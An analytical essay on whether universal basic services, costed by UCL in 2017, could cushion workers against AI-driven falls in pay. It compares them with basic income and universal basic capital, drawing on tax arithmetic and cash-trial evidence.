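# Universal basic services as a cushion against an AI-driven fall in wages

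## What universal basic services are, and why AI has raised the question

Universal basic services (UBS) is the proposal that the state provide life's essentials to everyone as a right, free at the point of use and collectively funded by the public. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) works this way, with taxpayers funding hospital care that is free to patients. Advocates of UBS want to extend the arrangement to things that most households now buy, such as bus travel, an internet connection and, for some, a home.

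The idea took its present form in October 2017, when the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London (UCL) published a costed scheme for the United Kingdom. In *Social prosperity for the future*, Portes, Reed and Percy (2017) argued that free services could leave people no worse off even if basic rates of pay fell by up to 30%. That claim is of interest now because AI that does people's work more cheaply than they do may lower their pay or leave them without a job.

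### What the scheme contains

*Universal Basic Services* (Coote, Kasliwal and Percy, 2019), UCL's follow-up study, defines each word of the name. "Services" are collective activities that serve the public interest. "Basic" means essential and sufficient, which is more than the minimum a person needs to survive. "Universal" means that everyone is entitled to the services they need, whether or not they can pay. A healthy person gets no operation and a childless couple gets no school place, so what a household gains from UBS depends on what it uses. The 2017 scheme allows private companies and voluntary bodies to provide services, as long as taxes fund them.

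Portes and colleagues chose the seven services on the UCL list because each one keeps people materially safe, lets them contribute to society, or lets them take part in its politics. Three were already public in Britain, "albeit with variable quality".

| Service | Position in Britain in 2017 | What the UCL scheme would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health care | Free through the NHS | Nothing new |
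| Education | Free at school age | Nothing new |
| Legal services and democracy | Already public | 650 local assemblies to oversee the new services |
| Shelter | Some social housing, with rent to pay | 1.5 million new social homes with no rent or council tax (the local property tax), and an allowance for utilities |
| Food | Free school meals and meals on wheels for some | A third of all meals for 2.2 million households that have trouble affording food |
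| Transport | Free bus passes for older and disabled people | Free local buses for everyone |
| Information | Households pay for it themselves | A basic phone package, home broadband and the television licence |

The shelter and food services in the table fall short of the definition because, as Portes acknowledged, neither would reach everyone who wanted it. The modelling puts all the new homes in the poorest fifth of households and all the meals in the poorest tenth. Buses and broadband are the only additions open to everybody. A worker on middling pay who took a cut because of AI would therefore get free bus travel and internet access, but probably not a free home unless the household first fell far down the income scale.

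### The social wage and the basic income

Advocates compare free services with lost pay by using the idea of a social wage, which is the value of public services to a person, expressed as the money income they replace. If a worker spends £20 a week on bus fares and the buses become free, her take-home pay could fall by £20 a week and she could still buy everything she bought before. The UCL claim about a 30% fall applies this reasoning to all four new services together. The bus example leaves out people who gain nothing, such as a colleague who cycles to work, and the tax that somebody has to pay to run the buses.

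The concept is much older than UBS. Coote and colleagues trace it to the historian R. H. Tawney, who wrote that most people's standard of living depended partly on "the social income which they receive as citizens". That income is already large. Coote and colleagues cite a study of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that buying the same essential services privately would cost a poor person about three quarters of their income. Anna Coote called UBS "a bigger and better social wage" when she made the case for it at a Labour Party conference in February 2018, according to New Socialist's *Labour's New Economics Conference*.

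The name UBS deliberately echoes universal basic income (UBI), a better-known proposal to pay every individual a regular sum of cash without a means test or a work requirement. Under a UBI, the worker in the example might receive £20 in cash and spend it on the bus or on anything else. The two proposals compete when the budget is fixed, and people often present them as rivals, but the UCL group's proposal also included cash. Portes and colleagues accepted that some needs are too personal for a public service to meet, and they modelled a basic income supplement of £20 a week, a small universal payment on top of the services.

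### How the idea developed

After the Second World War, the British state supplied essentials that most households could not afford, such as hospital care, and left people to buy others themselves. Later governments cut back free provision. They charged for prescriptions and raised the price of school meals and public transport, reasoning that help for the poor should come through targeted cash benefits. UBS would reverse this shift from free services towards charges and targeted benefits.

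Concern about automation was part of the proposal from the start. The launch text, which the Scottish Community Alliance (2018) reposted, recommended free housing, food, transport and IT to counter the inequality and job insecurity "posed by technological advances". The economist Portes set out the reasoning in a discussion paper in the 2017 report. He expected automation to bring more low-paid and insecure work and some risk of wider job losses, with the gains going mainly to people with scarce skills, senior managers and shareholders. He acknowledged that Britain then had high employment and very slow productivity growth, which one would not expect if robots were taking all the jobs.

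In February 2018 John McDonnell, shadow chancellor for the Labour Party, then in opposition, said in a speech published with Wainwright's introduction, *The new economics of Labour*, that the possibility of widespread automation had revived interest in UBI. A party working group was already studying UBI, and he asked it to look at UBS as well. The party committed itself only in September 2019, when it made free public services one of three "central pillars" of its economic programme, according to the Institute for Global Prosperity's *Labour's embrace of UBS "can renew social contract"*. Another was a cash safety net. Labour lost the general election that December.

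UCL's own list changed too. The 2019 follow-up added childcare and adult social care, which the original seven services had left out. Its list of services to strengthen or extend includes education, health care, care, transport, information and housing, but not food. According to a short history by the Hot or Cool Institute, later writers based UBS on a theory of human need and then made an ecological case for it. The 2017 costing is still the one people quote for figures on wages.

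### Three things a fall in wages can mean

People use the phrase "a fall in wages" for lower pay per hour, for the loss of jobs, and for a fall in the labour share. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, as opposed to the part paid to owners of capital and land. It can shrink while pay goes up, because

average pay = labour share × national income per worker.

If national income per worker doubles while the labour share drops from 60% to 33%, average pay still rises by 10%.

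Suppose, in round numbers, that a couple live on one wage from an insurance office, £600 a week after tax, and spend £60 of it on bus fares, phones and broadband. The insurer then buys AI software that handles most claims. The work now needs less skill, so the insurer cuts pay, and the couple's take-home pay falls by a tenth, or £60 a week. Free buses, phones and broadband would make up the full £60. The couple would also keep these services if the earner were promoted or took a second job, whereas a means-tested benefit would shrink as earnings rose.

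If the insurer closes the office altogether, the couple loses £600. The free services still save them £60 at most, and probably less, since some of those fares were for getting to work. The other £540 went on rent, food, heating, clothes and loan repayments. This household needs a replacement income, whether from unemployment insurance, a basic income or another job, and free services can only reduce the amount it needs. A rent-free home would reduce that amount considerably, if the couple qualified for one and one was available.

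This kind of job loss can happen without mass unemployment. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI, the Future of Work* that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and says a similar number may appear. Even if the total number of jobs held steady, the insurance clerk could still be out of work, without the skills for the jobs available.

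The labour share can fall without leaving the same couple short of money. Say their pay rises by a tenth, to £660, while national income per worker doubles. They can pay every bill they paid before, with £60 to spare, unless the newly rich bid up their rent. But they have become poorer relative to the people who own the software and the data centres. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why that group would be small. Each person has only one brain to hire out, but can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on to their children. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything, they quote US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. A shift of income from work to capital would therefore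 spread it less evenly.

A bus pass by itself does little about this. The couple would need a claim on the earnings of capital, either by owning some of it or through a government that taxes it and spends the proceeds on them. The government could spend those proceeds on services. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that Alaska's public wealth fund pays citizens a cash dividend while Norway's helps to finance public services. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) So a shrinking labour share is mainly a problem of who owns capital and who pays tax, and it doesn't settle whether people should receive their part in money or in services.

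The three can come together or in sequence. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment. If he is right, pay cuts would come first, and free services are best suited to that kind of loss. The services would become less and less adequate as redundancies followed.

### A policy debate about cash

Current policy talk about AI and incomes is mostly about cash payments. In late January 2026 the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* that the country would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", and suggested "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong learning for retraining. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, adds that Stockwood had earlier floated a tax on technology companies to fund the payments. His quoted remarks did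 not mention free services, although UCL had costed them for Britain. In Germany, Mureithi reports, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister thinks it could help cushion the disruption.

Researchers and AI companies also tend to favour cash or assets over free services. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses twenty-four interventions and favours a strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays cash to people whose income falls below a set level. The abstract of Growiec and colleagues' survey names basic income, gifts of capital, state-issued computing power and eight kinds of tax, but not free services. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes a little closer to proposing services. If unemployment stays below unprecedented levels, the company would expand unemployment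 insurance and add "basic-needs relief", which might include services. If unemployment goes higher, it mentions basic income, wealth funds and shared equity. Trammell and Ho include UBS in their catalogue of proposals, but call it "uncommon".

Much of this discussion concerns a future in which most people cannot earn a living, where cash or capital is the obvious response. Free services are more promising if people still work but earn less, so their neglect in this discussion is not evidence against them.

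The question is how much of each kind of loss free services could make up for, and who would pay for them. Much depends on how far earnings fall, whose earnings fall, and how much of a household's spending goes on things a state can supply. Households will always need money for some bills. AI may also sharply cut some of the costs of providing services, such as land, staff and fuel, while leaving others unchanged, so services may differ in how well they hold their value as wages fall. Cash, shares in capital or a guaranteed job might do more for the same money.

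Revenue may be the hardest problem. Portes and colleagues covered the cost of their proposal by lowering the personal allowance, the amount a person in the UK can earn before paying income tax, so most of the money would come from people's pay. A fall in wages would reduce that revenue just as more people came to rely on the services. Portes raised part of this problem in 2017, when he warned that the state would come to depend on tax from a small number of high earners, who might become less willing to pay it and better able to avoid it.

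## The case for free services and the UCL costing

In her foreword to the 2017 report by Portes and colleagues, Henrietta Moore, who directs the Institute for Global Prosperity, described poverty as the gap between what a basic life costs and what people have to spend. She argued that governments had concentrated on raising incomes through redistributive taxes and wage laws, and would achieve more by lowering that cost. The idea has obvious appeal if AI is going to hold down pay.

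Portes gave economic reasons for providing free services and not only cash. Some services benefit people who never use them, such as buses that take cars off crowded roads. Others run on networks that are cheapest when one system serves everybody. In health care, the seller knows far more than the buyer. Portes also expected free services to discourage work less than targeted benefits do, since people keep the services when their pay rises and may use a free bus to get to work.

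### Needs, shared risks and public luxury

Anna Coote and Ian Gough, a social policy scholar at the London School of Economics, later based the case for free services on human need. One objection to such services is that cash would let people choose what to buy. In *The Case for Universal Basic Services*, Gough (2020) accepted that UBS is open to this criticism and needs its own moral justification. His justification starts from the claim that everyone, everywhere, needs health, autonomy and the means to take part in society, and suffers serious harm without them. Meeting these needs requires more specific things, such as food, shelter, schooling and care.

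On this theory, needs differ from wants because they can be satisfied. Past a certain point, more food or shelter does a person no good, so a government can aim at enough for everybody and know roughly when it has succeeded. Gough adds that one need cannot stand in for another, since extra schooling doesn't help somebody who is hungry. That makes the social wage an awkward measure, because it adds homes, meals and bus rides together in pounds. If Gough is right, a weekly total that includes free broadband doesn't show that a family with no home is partway to having its needs met.

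The economist Guy Standing, a longtime advocate of basic income, thinks the theory gives the state too much say, and complains in *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income* that UBS would select in advance what people need. Coote and Gough replied in 2025 that the state would single out only everyday necessities and leave markets to distribute the rest. Gough would use citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then deliberate, to decide which services count. Coote and Gough's reply works well for a broadband line, which people use however they like, but less well for meals, where tastes differ. Coote herself accepted in a 2023 paper that people can generally buy food for themselves.

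Coote also emphasizes risk. Nobody knows in advance who will fall ill or grow frail, and the cost can ruin those who do, so it makes sense to share it through taxes. Losing a job to AI is similarly hard to foresee and expensive, but the person loses income, and free bus travel replaces little of it.

On equality, Gough draws on the OECD study that valued public services at about 76% of income for the poorest fifth of households and 14% for the richest fifth. So even if everyone pays the same share of income in tax, poor households gain overall. But health care and education make up about 65 of those 76 percentage points, and social housing makes up less than two. The evidence is mostly about services that Britain already provides free, and it's a weaker guide to the effects of free buses or broadband.

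To argue that public services are also more efficient, Coote and colleagues cite official figures on health care, on which the United States spent the equivalent of £6,311 per person and the United Kingdom £2,777. Life expectancy was nevertheless lower in the United States, at 78.8 years against 81.4. Life expectancy depends on much besides medicine, but such a large gap in spending is hard to explain away. Coote and colleagues acknowledge that good studies of public-sector efficiency are rare and that most concern health. Comparable savings seem unlikely for mobile phone contracts, which competing companies already sell cheaply.

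Gough defines solidarity as feelings of sympathy and responsibility that lead people to support one another, including strangers. Coote and colleagues expect shared services to strengthen it, partly by bringing together people from different social groups and partly by showing people how much they depend on each other. Charging can have the opposite effect. When nursery staff began to fine parents who collected their children late, the parents treated the fine as a price and felt free to pay it. Coote and colleagues also point to the Nordic countries, which have more universal services and tend to have stronger social ties. That counts against the worry that state provision crowds out neighbourly help, but the services may not have produced the ties, because societies whose members trust one another may be more willing to pay for universal services.

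Coote also argued in the 2023 paper that universal services create relatively stable employment, and that many jobs in caring and teaching depend on human relationships that robots and AI cannot replace. She cited no study of AI to support this. If she is right, spending on services would support some wages directly as well as making up for the fall in others.

*Universal Basic Services: Building public luxury*, published in March 2025 by Phil Jones, Liam Mullally and Julian Siravo for the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, is the most ambitious recent version. It proposes a public food service with community dining, a large expansion of public housing, and free broadband with device repair and training. It also treats culture and leisure as essentials, and would put libraries, outdoor swimming pools, galleries and sports facilities in every community. In *From basic services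 to public luxury*, Jones (2025) argues that "basic" is too low a standard, because people judge a school or a hospital by its quality, and what counts as good enough changes with their expectations. His model is the British Restaurant, a wartime network of subsidised public dining rooms, some with murals and pianos.

Better services would attract people who could afford to go elsewhere, which helps solidarity, but they would also cost more. If the acceptable standard rises with expectations, needs are no longer satiable in Gough's sense and the budget has no natural limit. The UCL group instead designed a package that a modest tax change could pay for.

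### How the £42 billion is made up

Howard Reed of the consultancy Landman Economics costed the four new services, working with Andrew Percy of UCL on housing and food.

Housing is the most complicated service to cost. Reed and Percy assumed 1.5 million new homes at £189,000 each, or £283.5 billion. If the government borrows that at 1.8%, its 30-year borrowing rate in 2017, and repays it in equal instalments over 30 years, the cost is £12.31 billion a year. Exempting existing and new social tenants from council tax adds £1.52 billion a year, and giving each household £1,250 a year for utilities adds about £3.4 billion. The government saves £4.2 billion a year in housing benefit, because tenants who pay no rent don't need it. The net cost is £13.03 billion a year, but this depends heavily on the interest rate and the price of a home. Construction would take seven years, so only a seventh of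 the homes would be ready for workers whose pay fell in the first year.

For food, Reed and Percy considered replacing every food bank, which would cost about £34 million a year, and a community food programme open to everyone, which would cost about £21.2 billion. They settled on providing a third of all meals for the 8% of households that had worried about affording food in the previous year. That is about 1.87 billion meals, rounded down to 1.8 billion in the summary. At £1.87 a meal plus 15% for overheads, the scheme would cost £4.03 billion.

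Working-age households were spending about £2 billion a year on bus fares, but free buses would attract more passengers. Reed therefore took the cost of the passes that older and disabled people already hold, about £2.25 per person per week, and applied it to everyone else, which gave £5.2 billion a year. This covers fares but not new vehicles or routes. Gough thought substantial investment in both would have to come first, and estimated this at a further 0.63% of GDP, more than twice the cost of the free fares.

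Information is the most expensive service, at £19.9 billion. Reed allowed £5 a week per household for broadband, £3.50 per adult for a phone and £2.80 per household for the television licence. An estimate based on actual household spending came to £16.5 billion, but the report used the higher figure.

| Service | Cost per year | Weekly value to a user | Same money as cash, per person per week | Who receives it |
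| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter | £13.0bn | £86.87 | £3.85 | 1.5 million households in the poorest fifth; existing social tenants get help with bills only |
| Food | £4.0bn | £12.96 | £1.19 | 2.2 million households, all assumed to be in the poorest tenth |
| Transport | £5.2bn | £21.20 | £1.54 | Anyone who travels by bus |
| Information | £19.9bn | £5.43 | £5.88 | Everyone |
| Total | £42.16bn | £126.46 | £12.47 | |

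The local assemblies that would run the services add another £3 billion. The UCL group estimated the total increase at 2.3% of GDP, or about 5% of government spending.

This total excludes childcare and adult social care, which joined the UCL list in 2019. Standing thinks £42 billion is a considerable underestimate for that reason, and quotes a figure of £33 billion a year for free childcare. UBS advocates reduce that figure to £1.7 billion by assuming that parents would take jobs, pay tax and claim less in benefits, which looks shaky when AI is removing jobs. But free childcare would be worth a great deal to the families who use it. Coote reports that a lone parent with one young child needed £23,465 a year for a socially acceptable standard of living in 2021, but only £15,879 without childcare bills. The difference is about £146 a week, more than the four UCL services combined.

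### Who would get £126 a week

Homes and meals, the two services that only poor households would get, account for nearly £100 of the £126.46. Anthony Painter, who reviewed the report for the Royal Society of Arts soon after it came out, calculated that a household that doesn't get one of the new homes would receive services worth £39 a week. That falls to £18 if the household doesn't use buses either, and to £5 if it also doesn't get the free meals. Painter concluded that the scheme was really "targeted living cost support" that would face the same political resistance as other welfare spending, and that people who took the food would face stigma.

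Critics on the left used the numbers in a similar way. New Socialist's *Universal Basic Services Won't Fix Our Economy* repeats Painter's figures and attributes the meagre offer to the UCL group's insistence that new taxes should cover the whole cost. Making the food programme universal would alone have added about £17 billion, which supports this explanation.

Even among poor households, only a minority would receive everything. Reed and Percy estimated that the new homes would meet 30% of housing need in the poorest tenth of households and 25% in the next tenth. The number of homes is fixed, so if AI pushed more households into poverty, each poor household would have a smaller chance of getting one.

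Targeting also brings back the problem with work incentives that Portes wanted to avoid. Standing asks whether the state would evict tenants who no longer needed a free home. Suppose an insurance clerk loses her job to AI, moves into a rent-free home and then finds work at her old salary. If she has to leave, the new job costs her £86.87 a week in lost housing support, but if she can stay, somebody poorer goes without. Social landlords already face this choice, but it is harder when the rent is zero.

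### The comparison with cash

The report compares £126.46 a week in services with the £12.47 a week each person would get if the government paid out the same money as a basic income. Portes and colleagues say that services "always deliver greater value" than cash for the same spending, but the two figures measure different things. The £12.47 is an average, calculated by dividing £42.16 billion among about 65 million people and 52 weeks. The £126.46 is what someone would gain by receiving every service, which very few people would. If each pound spent on services is worth a pound to the person who uses them, their average value is also £12.47 a week.

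Nearly all of the tenfold gap therefore comes from concentrating money on a small group, which a government can also do with cash. About £2.2 billion of the housing budget goes on relief for existing social tenants. The rest, divided among the 1.5 million households that would get the new homes, comes to about £139 a week each, while Reed and Percy put a home's value to its tenant at £86.87 a week. This comparison slightly undervalues the homes, because Reed and Percy valued them at social rents and a family leaving a private landlord would save more. The state would also own the buildings after 30 years, and cash alone might push up rents if nobody built more homes.

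None of the other services is valued at more than it costs either. Reed and Percy valued a meal at about what it cost before the 15% for overheads. For buses, Reed scaled the value to match the cost. Information is slightly worse than cash, at £5.43 against £5.88. A government buying broadband for the whole country might well negotiate a discount on the retail prices Reed used, but the report contains no estimate of one.

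The claim that UBS is cheaper than UBI needs similar care. Portes calculated that paying every citizen £73.10 a week, the rate of unemployment benefit at the time, would cost just under £250 billion a year, or 13% of GDP. That is about six times the cost of the services, but £73.10 is also about six times £12.47, so the two cost about the same per pound delivered. Standing adds that such figures are gross, and that a government would recover much of the money by taxing people on higher incomes and paying less in other benefits.

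Another problem with the £126.46 is that it mixes household and individual amounts. The housing figure is for a whole household, while the food figure is seven meals for one person and the bus figure is for one passenger. The £5.43 for information looks like an average per head, because at Reed's prices a person living alone would save £11.30 (£5 for broadband, £3.50 for the phone and £2.80 for the licence). With that saving included, a single person who used every service would gain about £132 a week. A couple who both used every service would gain about £170, or £85 each, because they would share one home and one broadband connection. If both had lost pay, each would therefore receive about a third less compensation than the £126.46 suggests.

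### Testing the 30% claim

Portes and colleagues claim that services could leave people with more "even if basic labour rates decreased by up to 30%". They don't say whose pay they mean, but £126.46 is 30% of about £422 a week. Percy later described the same £126 as like an 80% pay rise for people on the lowest incomes, which implies pay of about £158 a week. For the insurance clerk's household in the earlier example, which has £600 a week, £126 would be 21%.

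A generous reading would apply the 30% to pay before tax. Someone paying 20% income tax and 12% National Insurance, the British payroll tax, loses 68p of take-home pay for each pound cut from the wage. At those rates, £126.46 a week makes up for a cut of £186, which is 30% of a £620 weekly wage.

Either way, the person has to receive every service, and most people on £422 a week after tax wouldn't. By the report's figures, the poorest tenth of households gain an average of £75.96 a week after the tax change, which raises their income by 30%, so their average income must be about £250 a week. A household on £422 could still qualify if it had several children to support. A single worker on that wage almost certainly could not, and would get only the buses and the information service. At Reed and Percy's values, these are worth £26.63 a week, about 6% of that wage.

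The worker also has to pay for the scheme. Portes and colleagues funded it by cutting the personal allowance from £11,500 to £4,300. This makes another £7,200 of earnings taxable at 20%, which costs a basic-rate taxpayer £1,440 a year, or £27.69 a week.

| Basic-rate taxpayer who uses | Value of free services per week | Extra income tax per week | Net effect per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four services | £126.46 | £27.69 | +£98.77 |
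| Buses and information | £26.63 | £27.69 | −£1.06 |
| Information only | £5.43 | £27.69 | −£22.26 |

So a worker with no new home and no free meals is about a pound a week worse off before any fall in wages. If AI then cuts her £422 take-home pay by 30%, she is about £128 worse off, slightly more than the pay cut. With the £11.30 that a person living alone would save on information, the middle row becomes a gain of £4.81, enough to offset a pay cut of about 1%. Even for someone who uses all four services, the extra tax reduces the pay cut they can absorb from 30% to 23%.

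The insurance household looked better protected in the earlier example because free buses, phones and broadband saved it £60 a week, and the example left out the cost of funding them. With this tax change, the household would keep about £32 of the £60. The extra tax stays the same as pay falls, as long as the worker still earns more than £11,500 a year, so it takes a larger share of the lower wage.

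The 30% claim is therefore true only for the small group of people who receive a rent-free home and free meals while still earning a moderate wage. For most workers, the package offers little or no protection against lower pay, and those who rarely take the bus end up worse off.

### Gains and losses across the income scale

The package does much better as a measure against poverty. Reed and Percy found that the poorest tenth of households would gain 30% of their income on average, and the poorest three tenths 13%. Deciles 4 to 10 would lose about 2% on average. Households in deciles 5 to 10 would receive services worth £20.21 a week and pay £40.63 more in tax, a net loss of £20.42. The tax figure is higher than £27.69 because many of these households have two earners and some pay tax at higher rates. Percy argued that this was a modest price, since the total tax take would rise to around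 43% of GDP, close to the average for 19 EU countries.

The gain at the bottom may be somewhat overstated. The report gives the value of services to the average household in the poorest tenth as £83.23 a week, but the four components it lists add up to £72.23, and Portes and colleagues don't explain the £11 difference. The finding that the poorest households gain most is also partly an assumption, because Reed and Percy placed every new home in the poorest fifth and every free meal in the poorest tenth.

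Reed's separate results for the universal services are better for middle earners. If a smaller cut of £2,800 in the personal allowance paid for the information service alone, the bottom six deciles would gain on average. If a one-point rise in National Insurance paid for free buses alone, the bottom five would gain and the next three would roughly break even. Middle earners lose from the full package mainly because they also pay for other people's homes and meals, which may be a good use of their money but doesn't cushion a fall in their own wages.

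Portes cautioned that the results for information and transport are "purely static", meaning that they leave out changes in behaviour, such as people finding work because they can now reach it or look for it online. Including these changes could make the services look better. He called the analysis of housing and food even more illustrative, since it was meant only to show the broad effects of a large increase in provision. These limits are reasonable in a first attempt to show who gains and who pays. They matter more for the 30% claim, which concerns a large change in the labour market, because a static model holds constant things that such a change would alter, including the number of people who need a home and the tax collected on their pay.

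### Whether employers would pay less

If free services make it possible to live on a lower wage, employers might pay less and so capture part of the social wage. Portes and colleagues partly welcomed this. They listed the social wage's effect on pay as one way UBS would hold down costs, since the people who staff the services would also use them and might accept lower wages. They also argued that a high minimum wage eliminates small jobs that free services could make worthwhile. Yet they expected the added security to increase workers' bargaining power, which should push pay up.

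Critics of basic income have made the same charge against cash payments. A writer in Social Europe, a politics and economics magazine, called UBI a "wage subsidy to poor employers" that would spread badly paid part-time jobs, and preferred universal welfare services with stronger labour regulation. Another Social Europe article cites the Speenhamland system, under which English parishes topped up low wages from 1795, as evidence that public money can push wages down. But if help with living costs lets employers pay less, the objection applies to free housing as much as to cash.

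How much of the help employers capture depends on whether people have to work to get it. In an example from Econlib, an economics website, a worker earns $9 an hour and the government adds $6 for each hour worked. More people then want jobs, so the market wage falls to $8. The worker ends up with $14, and employers capture $1 of the $6 subsidy. The free services in the UCL scheme don't depend on working. A person who turns down a bad job keeps the bus pass, the broadband and the home, so there is no comparable increase in applicants to push wages down, and some people could hold out for better pay.

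That protection is limited because the scheme leaves the existing benefits system in place. Someone without a job would still need cash for food and clothes, and would still have to meet the job-search conditions attached to unemployment benefit. Even with free services, they couldn't refuse a job offer for long.

Advocates of UBS also differ on whether to set a wage floor. Coote would combine services with a real living wage and a guaranteed minimum income, which would stop employers from passing much of their workers' living costs to the state. The 2017 report leaves more room for pay to fall. That could suit some workers competing with AI, because they could live on less and so accept a wage low enough to keep their jobs, while a high wage floor might lead employers to choose the software. Taxpayers, however, would be helping to pay for the wage cut.

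## The cases for cash, for shares in capital and for keeping people in work

The UCL package would give most workers little protection against a pay cut. A government could instead use the £42 billion a year to pay out cash, buy shares for its citizens or create jobs. Some people who favour these options also want better public services, but they doubt that services should come first if AI is reducing people's earnings.

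### Cash and the freedom to choose

Economists usually presume that cash is better than a benefit in kind. A worker who gets £20 a week instead of a £20 weekly bus pass can still buy the pass, or she can cycle and spend the money on food. Cash leaves her at least as well off, as long as a bus runs near her home and the pass stays the same price.

Trammell and Ho give three main reasons for overriding this presumption. People may choose badly, for example by saving too little. Their choices may affect other people. And some things, such as public transport and policing, are cheaper when the state provides them in bulk. Trammell and Ho use the list to discuss whether governments should hand out capital, but it is also a useful test of the UCL services.

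The case for public provision over cash is strong for buses, because they relieve congestion and share one network. Broadband also depends on a network, though competition between suppliers may already have passed much of the saving on to customers. The case is weak for food, since most adults know what they like to eat, their choices have little effect on others, and supermarkets already buy in bulk. Housing doesn't fit these criteria neatly. Probably the best argument for public housing is that extra cash tends to raise rents where builders can't keep up with demand. On these grounds the state should provide some services and leave people to buy their own food, which is close to the position the UCL group reached in 2019.

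Standing makes a moral case for cash that he says would hold even if automation threatened nobody's job. He argues that today's wealth owes more to past generations than to what people do now, and that if society lets some people inherit private wealth, everyone should inherit a share of public wealth. He would pay this share as an equal dividend, financed by levies on commercial use of shared resources such as land, water and air.

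He also argues that cash makes people freer, because someone with her own income can say no to an exploitative employer, a spouse or an official. A free home could give some of the same freedom. A woman who wants to leave a violent partner needs somewhere to live. A public landlord with an empty flat might help her more than a small weekly payment would, but if no flat is available, she needs the money.

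Standing's third argument, which bears most directly on job losses, is that someone with no reliable income remains insecure even with free bus rides, childcare and broadband. Free services can also disappear. Standing points out that operators cut more than 3,000 British bus routes in about a decade. Some of these routes mostly carried passengers with free passes, for which the operators said the state paid them too little. If a government made all buses free without paying properly for them, some people could lose their bus service.

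Standing's best evidence that people want cash comes from Germany, where people who need social care can choose between free services and a smaller cash payment. Three quarters take the cash, because it lets them have relatives or other informal carers look after them at home. Their choice counts against assuming that a service is worth its full cost to the person who gets it. But the German payment goes to people who need care, whereas a basic income gives the same amount to everyone. He would add supplements for disabled and frail people, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, much as they do for a service.

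Advocates of services reply that needs vary too much for equal payments to meet them. Gough argues this too, and adds that people depend on shared systems they can't build themselves. No household can buy a bus route or a hospital with its basic income. OpenResearch, which ran a large trial of cash payments, accepted a version of this argument in its own summary, listing chronic illness, lack of childcare and high housing costs among the problems that cash alone cannot address.

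Supporters of universal basic services and supporters of basic income are closer than their slogans suggest. Standing says that services and basic income meet different needs, and Stronge, writing for Autonomy, calls the opposition between them "unfortunate". They still have to decide which should get any additional public money first.

### What a large cash trial found

The OpenResearch trial gives some idea of what people do with cash. In the trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 low-income people in two American states received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Assignment was random, so later differences between the groups should be due to the money. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Their average household income was about $29,900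 in 2019, and the larger payment added about 40% to that.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar the programme paid, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents, so the household was 71 cents better off. People spent most of the extra time on leisure, which presumably had some value to them.

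These effects are moderate and seem typical of larger trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised American trials with published results on employment. On average, the trials raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. Those four trials deserve more weight because many of the others were small and lost track of many participants.

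The results offer less support for the idea that cash lets people hold out for a better job. Recipients who were out of work stayed out 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out even small gains. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

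According to the University of Chicago Urban Labs, recipients increased their spending by at least $310 a month, with the largest increases going to food, rent and transport. Advocates of cash can argue from this that people buy essentials without the state choosing for them, and advocates of services that poor households lack exactly the things on the UCL list. The finding mostly shows that both policies would relieve the same pressures, at least for people on low incomes.

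The trial tested only cash, so it can't show whether free services would have reduced work by less. Free housing or transport worth $1,000 a month would also make people richer, so it should lead them to work somewhat less, as cash does. But free buses and childcare might offset this by making it easier to hold a job.

It is also weak evidence about an economy in which AI has removed much of the work. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* show that employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group as the United States recovered from the pandemic. Jobs were becoming easier to find, so people who worked less were mostly choosing to. If there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, the same reduction in hours might do no harm, because it would leave more work for others.

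The payments also supplemented earnings. A household that lost its whole $29,900 would have had $12,000 a year left, a very different situation from the one the trial measured. A permanent national payment could also change rents and wages and raise recipients' taxes. The trial could not show these effects, because 1,000 people spread over two states are too few to affect either rents or wages, and they paid no extra tax to fund the programme.

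### Shares in capital

A basic income redistributes income from capital without changing who owns the capital. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give every citizen income-yielding assets, such as shares. Growiec and colleagues examine UBC with a simple model of how incomes might change as AI improves.

In their model, production needs both physical capital and thinking, and more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. Physical capital includes computers and robots as well as ordinary machines, and both people and AI can supply the thinking. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, human thinking remains scarce and workers keep a stable share of national income in the long run, although AI's share may be larger for a while.

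Transformative AI, which can do every task better than people, would change this result. People would no longer be essential to production, and AI software would not be scarce, because its owners could copy it onto any suitable hardware. The amount of hardware would then be the main limit on production. The share of national income going to owners of physical capital would approach 100%, and people's incomes would depend almost entirely on how much of that capital they owned.

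Growiec and colleagues therefore conclude that only policies that spread ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would lastingly reduce inequality. They favour UBC, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income. They expect a tax on the use of AI models to work less well over time, because the software's share of income would shrink.

Universal basic capital and a tax-funded basic income could give people the same amount to live on. In the extreme case, taxing all capital income and sharing it equally has the same effect on incomes as giving everyone an equal stake. Over time, however, a stake grows with the capital stock, whereas a government has to keep raising a basic income. Rich owners would have reason to lobby against those increases or move their capital abroad.

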